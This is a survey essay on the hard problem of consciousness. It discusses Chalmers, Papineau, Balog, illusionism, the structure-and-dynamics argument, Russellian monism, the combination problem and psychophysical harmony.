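### Why Chalmers doubts that the identity can stand alone

Chalmers can agree that it makes no sense to ask why a thing is itself. But he objects that we can derive other identities, such as those of genes with DNA and water with H2O, from more basic truths, whereas a physicalist has to accept that N is the taste of chocolate without deriving it from anything. In other areas, he says, the only truths we accept without deriving them are basic laws. He describes treating such a truth as an identity rather than a law as "more akin to theft than to honest toil".

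Papineau doubts that anyone could derive even "water is H2O" from the physical truths, and points out that no one could derive "today is Tuesday" from them. Yet nobody finds it mysterious that today is Tuesday. The Tuesday example doesn't help him much. As Chalmers observes, what we learn when we find out the date depends on our own position in time, and someone who knew the whole history of the world but not which day was "today" would not be missing a fact about the world. But wherever and whenever she was, she could still fail to know what it is like for Mary to see a tomato. The dispute about water is harder to settle, because it depends on how much we already know about water just by having the ordinary concept of it.

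Even if Papineau is right that identities need no explanation, we still have to know that we are dealing with an identity. The person with the complete list can't tell this from the list, since she would find the same correlation if a basic law linked N with the taste. Papineau chooses the identity because it avoids epiphenomenalism. If the taste is physical, it can help make someone say "chocolate" even though physical causes suffice for everything physical. This is a serious reason to believe that N is the taste. It doesn't make the identity any more intelligible, though Papineau would say that there is nothing more to understand.

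### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers also has a general argument against the strategy, which is meant to apply whatever its defenders say is special about phenomenal concepts. Let P be the complete physical truth about the universe, and let C be the claim that our concepts have the special feature. Let E describe our epistemic situation, by which Chalmers means which of our beliefs are true and justified, and which tell us something substantial. Physicalists who use the strategy need P to explain C, and C to explain E. Chalmers argues that they can't have both:

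1. If we can conceive of P being true without C, then C is not physically explicable.
2. If we can't conceive of P being true without C, then C does not explain our epistemic situation.
3. So either C is not physically explicable, or C does not explain our epistemic situation.

The argument doesn't require zombies to be possible. It requires only that we can conceive of them, which the strategy's defenders accept.

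Premise 1 rests on the same reasoning as the original explanatory gap. If we can conceive of exact physical duplicates of ourselves whose concepts lack the special feature, then the physical truths don't make it clear why our concepts have it. The physicalist would then be explaining the original gap by appealing to a feature that leaves a similar gap of its own.

For premise 2, suppose that P guarantees C. Then zombies also have the special feature, since they are physically just like us. But Chalmers thinks they don't share our epistemic situation. He imagines Zombie Mary, who, like Mary, leaves her room and sees a tomato. Zombie Mary gains the ability to sort red things from others, and perhaps learns that she is in "this state". But she doesn't learn what it is like to see red, because seeing red isn't like anything for her. Both have the special feature, but only Mary learns something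 substantial, so the feature can't explain what she learns.

A physicalist might reply that Zombie Mary does learn something just as substantial about some other inner state of hers. Katalin Balog once suggested that when a zombie says it is conscious, it is talking about one of its brain states, and what it says is true. Chalmers finds this implausible. He thinks that if some zombies insisted they were conscious in a sense that goes beyond their functions, and others denied it, the ones who denied it would be right. He adds that we conceive of a zombie as having no inner life at all, not a different one that is just as rich.

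The comparison with quotation marks shows how the dilemma works. Suppose engineers built a system that could form thoughts like "that state: N", with N itself in the blank. Chalmers sees no reason to think the system would know anything different if they replaced N with another physical state that did the same job. It could refer to the state it was in, but it wouldn't know what the state was like. If we say instead that the state in the blank is an experience, we can understand how the system would know what it was like, but we have assumed an experience that the engineers' physical description gave us no reason to expect. Chalmers thinks Papineau's account explains too little and Loar's assumes too much, since Loar doesn't say how a neural state could present itself so directly to the person in it.

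### Balog's reply

Balog (2012) claims in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* that when someone thinks of her current experience by how it feels, the experience is literally part of the concept she uses. She says we can describe this fact in the language of experience or in physical language. The first description explains what Mary learns, but we can't see why the physical truths should make it true. The physical truths do explain the fact under the second description, but that description doesn't help us understand what Mary learns. So Balog accepts each half of Chalmers's dilemma for one of the descriptions, but she adds that both may describe the same fact. To rule this out, Chalmers would have to assume that a gap between descriptions shows that there are two facts, which the strategy's defenders deny.

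Chalmers himself says accepting this sort of gap is the most reasonable response for a physicalist. He objects only that the strategy does nothing to support physicalism, because a physicalist would need an independent reason to think the gap is harmless. Balog thinks it does give some support, because it shows how we could expect such gaps in a purely physical world. But she accepts that neither side can refute the other without assuming something the other denies. She calls this a stalemate, and thinks the only way to break it would be to compare the simplicity and explanatory power of each side's whole theory.

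If Balog is right, the gap doesn't refute physicalism, which is enough for her main purpose. But the strategy was attractive largely because it was supposed to explain the gap in physical terms. Balog can explain what Mary learns only by mentioning what experience is like, and she agrees that physical truths don't make this intelligible. The person with the complete list could therefore accept everything Balog says and still not see why N is the taste of chocolate, although she would know not to expect to.

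### Denying that there is anything to explain

Loar, Papineau and Balog let us keep all our concepts and only want us to stop inferring that there are two things because we have two concepts. Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish are more radical. In *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), Papineau describes them as strong illusionists, who believe that consciousness itself is an illusion. Weak illusionists say that consciousness exists but lacks some properties it seems to have, such as being non-physical. Papineau complains that this is just ordinary physicalism, and that Chalmers shouldn't group it with a view that Chalmers himself considers absurd.

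Dennett's comparison with unicorns clarifies strong illusionism. *Why Qualia Aren't Like Unicorns*, an essay that opposes his view, describes it as the claim that the redness of an afterimage, like a unicorn, doesn't exist, though people have false beliefs about it. We can explain why people once believed in unicorns without finding one. Similarly, Dennett would explain why people believe in the redness. Neuroscientists could in principle do this by finding the mechanism that produces the belief, which would be an easy problem in Chalmers's sense. Strong illusionists also avoid the dilemma, because they deny that Mary learns a truth about what red is like and so don't have to explain how she knows it.

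Chalmers replies that if we could explain everything people say about their experiences, we might lose our reason to believe that other people have experiences, but each of us would still have reason to believe in our own. An illusionist will answer that our beliefs about our own experiences are exactly where the illusion occurs. People do make mistakes about their experiences, but it is much harder to believe that someone eating chocolate is wrong to think it has any taste at all. Dennett and Frankish would close the gap between the brain and experience by denying the felt quality of experience, the half of the problem that most people are surest of.

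Some philosophers whose views are similar to those of strong illusionists prefer to say that consciousness exists and consists of functions such as attention and report. Chalmers thinks the two groups disagree only about how to use the word "consciousness". Both want to give up the concept of experience as something more than its functions, whereas Nagel wants a successor concept that keeps how the taste of chocolate feels and shows why that feeling can't exist without N.

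### Should scientists use a different concept?

In *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025) argue that the Hard Problem depends on what they call an inscrutable concept of consciousness, which people base on intuition rather than theory. They point out that if intuition had to explain how water could be H2O without chemistry, there would be a hard problem of water too, and countless others. In science, theories bridge such gaps, usually in several steps. Nobody tries to explain what an animal is directly in terms of atoms, and they don't expect anyone to explain experience directly in terms of neurons. They hope for a psychological theory between the two, perhaps one that explains how some mental states become conscious by appealing to others that are not conscious.

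This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on a feeling that brains and experiences are too different. Levine and Chalmers don't, since they assume we know all of chemistry and neuroscience and still find a difference between the two cases. Rosenthal and Weisberg call the Hard Problem a symptom of lacking a widely accepted theory, but everyone could accept a theory without understanding why it was true. Chalmers's basic laws would be such a theory if anyone found them.

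Rosenthal and Weisberg want researchers to rely on concepts that a theory can inform. Nagel would welcome this part of their proposal, but a concept would not satisfy him just because it belonged to a successful theory.

Tim Bayne's *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?* (2026) raises a more basic doubt: the word "consciousness" may not belong in science. Researchers use it variously for sentience, awareness and experience. A good scientific concept groups things that share an underlying nature, but "consciousness" may group things that don't belong together, or leave out things that should be included. Bayne cites a 1988 paper by the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, who argued that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and pre-seventeenth-century English had no equivalent of "phenomenal consciousness". In Mapudungun, an Indigenous language of Chile, the nearest word is *rakizuam*, which also covers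 a person's awareness of depending on other people and the natural world.

Bayne admits that this settles nothing, since these languages had no words for quarks either. But it suggests that people can think about minds without making consciousness the central idea. If Bayne's suspicion is right, scientists may have to divide what we now call consciousness into several kinds of thing, or draw its boundaries differently. This could matter a great deal to someone trying to work out whether bees are conscious, but less to the person with the complete list, who can ask why N goes with the taste of chocolate without using the word "consciousness". Bayne's replacements would be meant to help scientists classify and explain mental phenomena, so unlike Nagel's successor concept, they would not have to resolve her question.

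### Parts, wholes and properties

The trouble may instead lie in much more general concepts. Nagel suggested that our present concepts are inadequate, and Stark (2025), in *Our "Cognitive Limitations" and the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, tries to identify which ones. Stark blames two pairs that philosophers use to relate the brain to experience: part and whole, and thing and property. They sometimes treat the brain's parts as making up an experience, and sometimes treat experience as a property of the brain.

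The idea of parts and wholes lets us understand how things with very different qualities can be related. Tyres are round and rubbery, but they are parts of a car that is sleek and comfortable. However, a car and its tyres are all objects. Neurons are objects too, but a pain is usually thought to be a property, and it is unclear how objects could be parts of a property.

If we say instead that pain is a property of the brain, we no longer have this difficulty, since objects have properties. But Stark thinks we then have another, because we can recognise the property of being an engine in an engine but can't recognise the taste of chocolate in a brain. So each pair of concepts helps with one difference between brain and experience but not the other.

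Stark finds the same pattern in debates about zombies, panpsychism, how minds affect bodies, and whether different physical systems could have the same mental state. In the zombie debate, Eric Olson compares the brain and the conscious mind to a lump of bronze and the statue it makes up. A reclining figure by Henry Moore may look languorous, but we wouldn't call the bronze languorous too, because then there would be two languorous things in the same place. By the same reasoning, your brain has chemical and electrical qualities, but only the mind it makes up feels pain. Olson concludes, oddly, that your own brain is a zombie, which would make zombies easy to conceive of.

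The pattern may not explain why we are puzzled. Stark's claim that we can't recognise a taste in a brain is close to the original puzzle, so it gives us no independent reason to blame the concept of a property. Papineau and McLaughlin could also avoid both pairs of concepts. They say that N *is* the taste of chocolate, and identity doesn't relate a whole to its parts or an object to its properties.

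Of these proposals, Stark's is the closest to Nagel's, since Stark also thinks we may need to get beyond our present concepts before we can understand the link. But Nagel describes what a new concept of mind would have to do, whereas Stark thinks two general ways of relating things may be holding us back. Stark doesn't say what should replace them, and expects overcoming them to be at most one necessary step towards a solution.

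## Could a new concept of the physical close the gap?

Many people who think our present concepts are inadequate expect science to supply better ones. They accept that nobody can now derive the taste of chocolate from a description of state N, but they think someone could after a conceptual advance in physics or neuroscience. Chalmers calls this view type-C materialism, where "materialism" means the same as physicalism. On this view, zombies seem conceivable to us only in the way that a false mathematical conjecture can seem coherent until someone refutes it. Chalmers finds the view attractive but argues that it is unstable, because anyone who works out how the gap could close will end up holding a different view.

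### Structure and dynamics

His argument is a fuller version of the one he gives about third-person data, and has three premises:

1. Physical descriptions tell us only about structure and dynamics.
2. Truths about structure and dynamics a priori entail only more truths of the same kind.
3. Truths about experience are not of that kind.

If all three are true, no physical description a priori entails a truth about experience, however advanced the science behind it.

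The way physicists describe a particle shows why someone might accept that physics gives us only structure and dynamics. Physicists specify the particle's position, the values of quantities such as its mass and charge, and how these change. They distinguish mass from charge by what each does. For example, an object's mass determines how strongly it resists acceleration, but physicists don't add a further account of what mass is.

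People often object that physics is unfinished, so we can't know what a complete physics would explain. Chalmers replies that we only need to know what kind of description it would give. Relativity replaced separate space and time with a four-dimensional spacetime, whose geometry depends on the matter in it. In quantum mechanics, a system's state is a wave function, which physicists represent in an abstract mathematical space and which changes according to an equation. Newton had neither concept, but both describe structures and how they change.

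In relational interpretations of quantum mechanics, a system has a physical state only relative to other systems. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* points out that the laws that relate different systems' points of view are the same for every observer, although defining states this way might seem to bring points of view into physics.

Chalmers also gives a reason to expect future physics to describe only structure and dynamics. He argues that when we observe an object from outside, we learn only about its structure and what it does. Physicists introduce new properties to explain such observations, and he thinks more structure and dynamics will always be enough to explain them.

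Even if structure and dynamics entail only more structure and dynamics, the results can be surprising. A hurricane would be very hard to predict from the equations for individual molecules, but it is still a pattern of moving air and water. Chalmers thinks we can deduce something from a lower-level description only if our concept of it contains a "conceptual hook", something the description could satisfy. Our concept of life has one, because it is largely a concept of what living things do. He finds no such hook in the concept of experience. Mary could learn about structure and dynamics at every level, from particles to the whole visual system, and still not know what it is like to see red.

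Chalmers thinks we can't explain experience by first explaining how the brain represents things and then explaining experience as a kind of representation, because the two steps use "representation" in different senses. In the first sense, a brain represents a tomato if it responds to the tomato and guides a hand towards it. A physical description could entail that, but it wouldn't follow that anyone was having an experience. In the second sense, someone represents a tomato if she has an experience as of a tomato. Experience does follow from this kind of representation, but we can't derive it from the physical description.

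### Where the ways out lead

Someone who still expects the gap to close could say that experience will turn out to be a matter of functions, and that we are too confused to see this yet. She would agree with Dennett about experience and differ from him only in thinking that the decisive insight is still to come.

She might instead expect physicists to include experience in their theories. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, for instance, a wave function collapses when a conscious being observes the system. Physics would then entail truths about experience, but only because it already treated experience as fundamental. Chalmers would classify this as a dualism in which experience affects the physical world, or perhaps as Russellian monism.

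Russellian monists think that physicists describe only what matter does, and that a complete description would include matter's intrinsic nature, from which experience might follow. Others, such as Papineau and Balog, accept that the gap will never close but deny that physicalism requires it to.

Chalmers thinks McGinn is really a Russellian monist, and that Nagel is either a Russellian monist or a physicalist who accepts a gap that can't be closed. He says much the same about Churchland, except that she may reject the distinction between what we can know a priori and what we learn by observation. In that case, he argues, we can still ask whether she thinks the functions are all there is to explain, and the same choices arise.

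The argument has a fairly narrow target. Mărăşoiu (2020), in *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, points out that it is no objection to physicalists like Papineau, who already accept its conclusion, and that it begs the question against those who think experience is only structure and function. The argument is also compatible with the missing-concepts view. If Chalmers is right about McGinn, for example, McGinn can still say that we lack the concept that would explain experience, but he can't expect it to be another concept of structure.

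### What counts as structure?

Philosophers in this debate have used "structural", "relational", "dispositional" and "extrinsic" more or less interchangeably, but Morris (2016) notes in *Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables* that they don't mean the same thing. In *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, Stoljar considers three definitions of a structural truth and argues that Chalmers's argument fails on each.

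If a structural truth is one about how things are related, then physics isn't purely structural, because it can also describe properties that are not relations, such as a ball's shape. Truths about such properties can also follow from truths about relations. If we know how all the points in a region are related in space, we can work out the region's shape. And some truths about experience are relational, such as that one pain is more intense than another.

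The example of shape gives little hope of deriving an experience, since a region's shape is as spatial as the distances between its points. It suggests that "relational" is the wrong word for what Chalmers means. Derk Pereboom offers a better distinction. A ball's roundness is intrinsic because the ball has it apart from its relations to other things, but it consists entirely in spatial relations among the ball's parts. Pereboom therefore calls it only *relatively* intrinsic. An *absolutely* intrinsic property would not consist in relations at all, even among a thing's parts. If we count relatively intrinsic properties as structural, shape is no longer a counterexample.

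Chalmers now calls a truth structural if we can express it using only the vocabulary of space and time, laws, mathematics and logic. For instance, instead of mentioning electrons, we would say that there are things whose properties make them move, by law, in particular ways.

Stoljar objects that this doesn't fit with Chalmers's claim elsewhere that spatial words pick out whatever properties normally cause our spatial experiences. If they do, a description of where things are already refers to experience, and it may be easy to derive a truth about experience from it. The argument would then fail for a trivial reason.

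Roelofs (2018), in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, answers with an example. Suppose the things that most often have a certain shape are happy tortoises, so we name it "the T-shape". Someone then tells us that, in another possible world, the T-shape belongs to the things that most often have it in ours. We can deduce that the other world contains happy tortoises, but nobody would conclude that shapes entail happiness. The deduction works only because the description compares the other world with ours. Roelofs therefore proposes that the structural truths about a world should concern that world alone. A zombie world can then contain the properties that cause spatial experiences here, even though they cause none there. This restriction seems fair, since without it we could derive almost anything from anything in the same way.

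Chalmers could also avoid the difficulty by defining spatial words in terms of laws and mathematics. But then, Stoljar argues, we would learn from physics only that certain things have certain properties, and that laws connect some of these properties. We could know any number of such truths about the Earth before life began and still be unable to tell that a volcano had erupted. Chalmers could instead leave spatial words undefined. Stoljar replies that scientists may introduce new words as they learn what space really is, and we can't rule out in advance that some of them will bear on experience.

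Mărăşoiu objects that even some everyday physical truths aren't structural, and doubts that anyone could translate "a bowl of cherries is on the table" into the language of fundamental physics without leaving something out. If Chalmers's argument shows a gap between mind and matter, it may show an equally deep gap between bowls of cherries and particles, which nobody believes in. But Chalmers's argument requires only that such truths be deducible from physics, not that they be translatable into its language. He and Jackson argued that someone could work out that water is H2O without having a definition of water, and an ideal reasoner who knew where all the particles were could presumably work out in the same way that the bowl is on the table. Mărăşoiu adds that the translation might need infinite detail, which no human being could handle, but Chalmers is asking what ideal reasoning could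 achieve.

### Could experience itself be structural?

Experiences have structure. Orange, for example, looks more like red than like blue. If we could derive this structure from the structure of the visual system, we might hope to derive the experience along with it.

Chalmers replies that the two structures are of different kinds. Orange and red are similar in how they look, whereas a physical description gives positions in space or in some abstract ordering. We could match three dials to the hue, saturation and brightness of every colour, so that their settings had the same order as the colours, but it wouldn't follow that the dials saw anything. Requiring the ordering to also play the right part in controlling a person's behaviour would help only if an ordering that plays this part is all there is to seeing colours, which is Dennett's view.

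Stoljar has a more cautious objection to Pereboom's definition. The argument works on that definition only if at least some experiences involve absolutely intrinsic properties. Suppose someone feels as if she is touching velvet. She can tell by introspection what the feeling is like, but Stoljar doubts that she could tell in the same way whether it consists in relations among simpler things she doesn't notice. Pereboom has argued that we can conceive of all the relational truths holding without the feeling. Stoljar answers that if the feeling does consist in relations, we only seem to conceive of this.

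This makes the argument much less useful against someone who doubts that zombies are conceivable. It was supposed to explain why physical truths don't entail experience, but if we have to appeal to something very like a zombie to show that experience isn't structural, the argument gives us no separate reason to believe in the gap. It can still explain what the cases of Mary and the zombies have in common, if we already accept them.

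Stoljar defends an alternative he calls Nagelian monism. On this view, an ideal, completed physics may include properties very different from those in current physics, and experience may follow from them. We needn't suppose that these new properties are the hidden natures of things, or draw a sharp line between structure and what underlies it.

Like McGinn, Chalmers doubts that physicists would ever have reason to introduce such properties, but scientists might do so to explain physical and introspective data together, as Nagel suggests. Chalmers allows that we might learn about the basis of experience this way, but he wouldn't count what we learned as more structure and dynamics. So the disagreement is partly about what to call "physical", but Stoljar also thinks nobody knows enough to say what sort of concept would be needed. He has shown that Chalmers's argument falls short of a proof,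 though neither he nor anyone else has described a structural concept that would let us derive experience.

### What Russellian monists think is missing

If Chalmers's argument succeeds, Russellian monism is the version of the missing-concepts view that it does not rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* describes the view as three claims: physics describes only structure and dynamics, some further properties underlie these, and those properties are relevant to experience. Bertrand Russell made the first claim in the 1920s, and the encyclopedia traces similar views back to Leibniz.

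A ball rolls when someone pushes it because it is round. Similarly, an object might resist acceleration because of some underlying property, which physicists call "mass" but describe only by its effects. The concept we lack would be of what that property is in itself. Philosophers call such properties "quiddities" or, because we know so little about them, "inscrutables".

Russellian monists disagree about what such a concept would reveal. The panpsychists among them think the underlying properties are themselves experiences, though an electron's would presumably be extremely simple and quite unlike ours. Others think they are what Chalmers calls protophenomenal properties, which there is nothing it is like to have individually but which make up an experience when arranged in the right way. Chalmers adds that truths about these properties, perhaps together with truths about structure, must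 a priori entail truths about experience. Without this requirement, an ordinary physicalist who accepts that the gap can't be closed could call almost any property of particles protophenomenal.

On this view, Mary didn't know everything about the physical world, because her lessons covered only its structure and dynamics. When we try to imagine a zombie, we imagine something with the same structure as a person but overlook what underlies that structure. And the person with the complete list can't see why N goes with the taste of chocolate because her description of N leaves out the nature of the matter involved. Russellian monists also don't have to change the laws of physics to let experience affect what people do, since they take the properties that make up experience to be the ones that underlie all physical causes. Chalmers says the view is in some ways the most appealing of those he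 considers, but largely for aesthetic reasons, and he thinks the force of those reasons is unclear.

Some philosophers think the world may consist only of structure or dispositions, with nothing underlying them, and physics alone can't rule this out. Chalmers objects that such a world would seem to have no substance or qualities.

It is also hard to find a concept that is unfamiliar enough. Pereboom suggests several candidates from the history of philosophy, including John Locke's notion of solidity, the property that lets a body keep others out of the space it occupies. But Mary could learn all about solidity in her black-and-white room and still not know what it is like to see red. Critics of the protophenomenal version say the same would be true of any property that isn't itself an experience. Torin Alter replies that a textbook can convey any truth about structure in colourless language,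 but perhaps not every truth about protophenomenal properties. That would protect Russellian monism from the objection, but physicists then couldn't teach the missing concept the way they teach relativity, and people might be able to acquire it only by having certain experiences.

### The combination problem

Suppose Russellian monists are right, and the particles in a person's brain each have a simple experience. Her brain then contains a vast number of tiny subjects, but only one person seems to be tasting the chocolate. Russellian monists have to explain how the tiny subjects combine to form her, a difficulty William James raised in 1890. It seems possible for any group of subjects to exist without a further subject. This is the best-known form of the combination problem, which Chalmers considers "easily the most serious problem" for Russellian monism.

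The character of our experience is puzzling too. It is unified and has boundaries, and parts of it seem smooth and uniform, like the blue of a clear sky. Chalmers asks why we shouldn't expect billions of separate particles to produce something more like a jagged collection of spikes. Like Nagel, he thinks we don't really understand how experiences combine.

The combination problem could reopen the gap that the new concept was meant to close. Suppose we tell the person with the complete list what each particle in the brain is like in itself. She could still ask why the particles make up someone tasting chocolate, and not just many subjects with simple experiences of their own. Her question has the same form as the zombie argument, since she can apparently conceive of all the parts without the whole. A philosopher who rejects physicalism because zombies are conceivable therefore cannot easily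 dismiss her question.

Chalmers replies that the two gaps differ. We have a principled reason to think that experience can't follow from structure and dynamics, but our only reason to doubt that it follows from protophenomenal properties is that we don't know what they are like. This is a reasonable defence of the protophenomenal version, because we can't conceive of such properties clearly enough to be sure that they could exist without adding up to a person's experience. It helps panpsychists less, because James's argument relies on the concept of a subject, which we already have, and it is hard to see what we could learn about simple subjects that would make it obvious that they form a larger one.

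Some Russellian monists suggest that introspection doesn't show us everything our experiences contain. A taste may seem simple even if it combines sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami, and an experience of blue might likewise contain many simpler elements that we never notice. But the example involves only one person's tastes, so it doesn't help us understand how many subjects could become one.

Others try to avoid building experiences out of the natures of particles. Philip Goff has suggested starting with the experience of the universe as a whole, but then he has to explain how individual people's experiences come from it, which seems no easier. Another idea is that our experiences are the intrinsic natures of whole brain states and needn't be built from simpler ones. Chalmers objects that if the particles already determine everything the brain does, these larger natures would have no effects.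 If they do affect the particles, he argues, the view is indistinguishable from a dualism in which experience affects the physical world.

A Russellian monist could instead say that the natures of particles *cause* our experiences, according to laws, rather than constitute them. The monist would then no longer have to show how simple experiences could amount to a complex one. But even with a perfect concept of the particles' natures, we couldn't derive the taste of chocolate from them without also knowing the laws. There would still be a gap, now between the particles' natures and our experiences, and the laws would be much like the ones Chalmers proposed for linking the brain to experience.

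## Would a complete set of laws explain experience?

Chalmers wants basic laws that link the brain to experience, and a Russellian monist who can't solve the combination problem may need similar laws. If scientists found them all, the person with the complete list of brain states and their matching experiences could derive every entry from them, including the one that pairs brain state N with the taste of chocolate. On the regularity view, she would have nothing left to understand. Nagel would say she still lacks the explanation that matters, because she doesn't know why the laws hold.

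### Positing and explaining

Earp (2012), in *I can't get no (epistemic) satisfaction*, accepts that there is a Hard Problem and that no mechanism in the brain would solve it. But he accuses Chalmers of a bait and switch, the same charge Chalmers had made against researchers who begin a paper with the mystery of experience and end it with a theory of something easier, such as report. Earp thinks Chalmers does much the same when he sets out to explain why there is experience and then takes experience as basic. To explain a thing, Earp says, we must at least refer to something else and show how the thing follows from it, which is much harder than just positing it.

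Earp also thinks that a good explanation gives "epistemic satisfaction", a sense of understanding that was missing before. In an example he takes from Neil Campbell, you tell Oedipus that tomorrow's family reunion will be awkward because he slept with Jocasta, and he doesn't see the problem. If you say that he slept with his mother, he will. Both statements are true and describe the same event, but only the second helps him understand. Earp allows that experience may be basic. He objects only that being told this doesn't help us understand why experience exists.

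Soleiman's *Adjusting our epistemic expectations* (2015) replies that Earp has misjudged which part of Chalmers's theory explains experience. Chalmers takes experience as basic so that researchers can look for the laws that connect it with the brain, and those laws provide the explanation. They relate an experience to neural activity, which is something other than experience, so they meet Earp's own minimum requirement for an explanation. Soleiman also distrusts epistemic satisfaction as a test. One person might cry "Eureka!" on hearing a psychophysical law while another feels nothing, and we learned what to find satisfying from cases in which scientists explained one physical thing by another.

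Both of them are partly right, because they have different questions in mind. One is why someone is tasting chocolate rather than mint, which the laws and the facts about her brain can explain. The other is why brains come with any experience at all, and the laws only state that they do. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance would be true even in a world where nothing had any experiences, so it doesn't begin to answer the second question, although Soleiman suggests it does.

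The Oedipus story fits Nagel's view better than Earp's general point. Oedipus understands because he hears a new description of someone he already knows, and Nagel hopes a new description of N would help us understand the taste of chocolate in the same way. But the story doesn't show that only such a description would count as an explanation.

Mills (1996), in *Giving up on the hard problem of consciousness*, had already argued that a theory can't solve the Hard Problem if it takes the link between brain and experience as fundamental. He concluded that the problem has no solution, but didn't think this made consciousness less scientifically respectable. Chalmers answered that Mills had replaced the Hard Problem with the "impossible problem" of explaining experience in purely physical terms. He thinks a basic law could still explain why N comes with the taste, as Newton's law of gravitation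 explains why an apple falls.

Mills compared such an explanation to saying that a sheep is black because it belongs to the class of black things. Chalmers agrees that this explains nothing, and says that a law like "certain oscillations yield consciousness" would be little better, because it is too complicated to be basic. A basic law explains its instances only if it is much simpler than they are. So for Chalmers, whether the laws would explain experience depends on how simple they turn out to be.

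### Gaps between levels

Nagel finds this kind of dualism profoundly unsatisfactory. He thinks that if experience depends on the brain and we can't say how, there is something fundamental we don't know. Chalmers answers that unexplained links are common in physics. An engineer can explain how a remote control turns on a television by describing the circuits and the signal between them, but she can't say why the basic laws of electromagnetism hold. Mark Price had suggested that there is a gap like this between every cause and its effect, and that we have got used to most of them. Chalmers agrees, and thinks all these gaps exist because the basic laws could have been different.

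He also points out a difference that helps Nagel. The gap in the television example is between one physical event and a later one, whereas the gap between N and the taste of chocolate seems to be between a lower level and a higher one. Chalmers accepts that we find no such gap elsewhere. For example, once biochemists have described what the molecules in a cell do, they don't need a further law to conclude that the cell is alive. The facts about the molecules could have been different, but given those facts, the cell has to be alive.

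To Chalmers, this means only that an ordinary kind of gap appears in an unusual place. Nagel can say that the unusual place should make us suspicious, since wherever else a higher level depended strictly on a lower one, scientists eventually found out how. The two rely on different parts of the history of science. If experience is as basic as charge, it isn't a higher level of anything, and Nagel's examples may not be relevant. But N involves an enormous number of neurons, so Schaffer's objection to basic laws about such things applies again.

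### Nomological danglers

The physicalist J. J. C. Smart thought that dualists would be left with "nomological danglers", a phrase he took from Herbert Feigl. "Nomological" means having to do with laws. Smart pictured experiences as depending on the physical world through special laws, with nothing physical depending on them.

One objection to danglers is that they don't help explain anything else. Earp notes that when physicists accepted electromagnetic forces as basic, they could use them to explain other phenomena. If physical causes suffice for everything physical, accepting experience as basic doesn't help explain how a hand moves. Chalmers replies that experience is one of the things we set out to explain, so our reason for believing in it doesn't depend on whether it helps explain something else. This is a good defence of believing in experience, but a weaker one of the laws, which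 would explain only experiences, while the laws of electromagnetism explain magnets, lightning and light. Chalmers could also stop experience from dangling by letting it have physical effects or making it the intrinsic nature of matter.

Smart also objected to what the laws would have to connect. He expected physicists to discover surprising new basic laws, but only laws about simple constituents. In a passage that Schaffer quotes at the start of his paper on the physical correlate, Smart says he can't believe in a basic law about "configurations consisting of perhaps billions of neurons".

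A dualist might reply that basic laws sometimes include quantities that aren't basic. Schaffer himself mentions Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, *F* = *ma*. Force is the sum of all the separate forces on an object, and acceleration is the second derivative of its position, so neither is basic. He and Michael Hicks have argued that physicists allow derived quantities into their laws when this makes the equations simple enough. But nobody could define N in terms of particles in one line, as anyone can with a sum or a derivative.

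There might also be far too many laws, one for each kind of experience. The answer to this is that one law can cover many cases. Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, writes the dualist's law in roughly this form:

For any person *x*, if *x* is in physical state *P*, then *x* is conscious of quality *f*(*P*).

Here *f* is a function that maps each physical state to a quality, such as a shade of red. If the states of the visual system form an ordering, *f* might map positions in that ordering onto positions in the ordering of colours. A single law would then cover every colour anyone could see, including shades nobody had yet tested.

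This helps only if *f* is simple. If the shortest way to write *f* down is a table of states and qualities, the person with the complete list learns nothing new from it. *f* may be simple for colours, but nobody knows whether a simple function could also cover tastes, moods and pains.

### Why pain goes with avoidance

Even a few simple laws might leave something puzzling. Pautz describes two patterns of brain activity. Eating rotten flesh causes the first, which makes people stop eating, and eating oranges causes the second, which makes them eat more. In our world the first pattern goes with a disgusting taste and the second with a sweet one. But if the laws are contingent, these pairings could have been reversed. Oranges would then have tasted of rotten flesh, and people would still have eaten them eagerly and called them delicious, because the physical causes of their behaviour would have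 been the same. Or the laws might have paired every brain state with the same experience, a lukewarm feeling all over the body.

Chalmers himself has said that it seems lucky that we don't live in a world like this. Pautz tries to state exactly what is lucky. He assumes that experiences are distinct from all physical and functional states, that physical causes suffice for everything physical, and that some experiences give us reasons by their nature, as pain gives us a reason to want it to stop. If all this is true, the laws follow a remarkable pattern. They repeatedly pair a brain state that makes a person do something with an experience that gives her a reason to do it. Philosophers call this match psychophysical harmony.

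The person with the complete list of laws could discover the pattern just by reading the list. She might accept each basic law without asking why it holds, as physicists do, and still wonder why the laws as a group fit so well with what people have reason to do. This is a more serious difficulty than Earp's, because physicists too would look for an explanation if a set of apparently independent laws showed such a pattern.

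Evolution doesn't explain why injury feels painful rather than pleasant, although many people expect it to. Natural selection explains why animals have brain states that make them avoid injury, and Chalmers points out that psychophysical laws would then ensure that they also have the matching experiences. But selection would have favoured the same brain states if the laws had paired them with pleasure. Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought*, an opinion article, makes a similar point about creatures whose experiences affect their behaviour. If pleasure made them scream and run from a knife, they would have evolved to feel pleasure when stabbed, and they would have survived as well as we do.

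A dualist can explain the harmony by denying that physical causes are enough to produce our behavior. Perhaps people pull their hands out of the fire partly because the pain is bad. The dualist has to say that the badness itself moves us, not just that pain has effects, because the creatures who run from pleasure show that an experience might have the wrong effects. If the badness does move us, neuroscientists should find events in the brain that earlier physical events don't fully account for.

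Pautz explains that physicalists who identify pain with a brain state can more easily explain why we avoid it, because they don't believe in two separate things that have to match. They can say that a bad sensation is roughly one we want to be without, and that wanting to be without it is roughly being disposed to avoid it, so it is no surprise that we avoid bad sensations. But they then have to give up the idea that pain is bad because of what it is like, which is how it seems to most people in pain.

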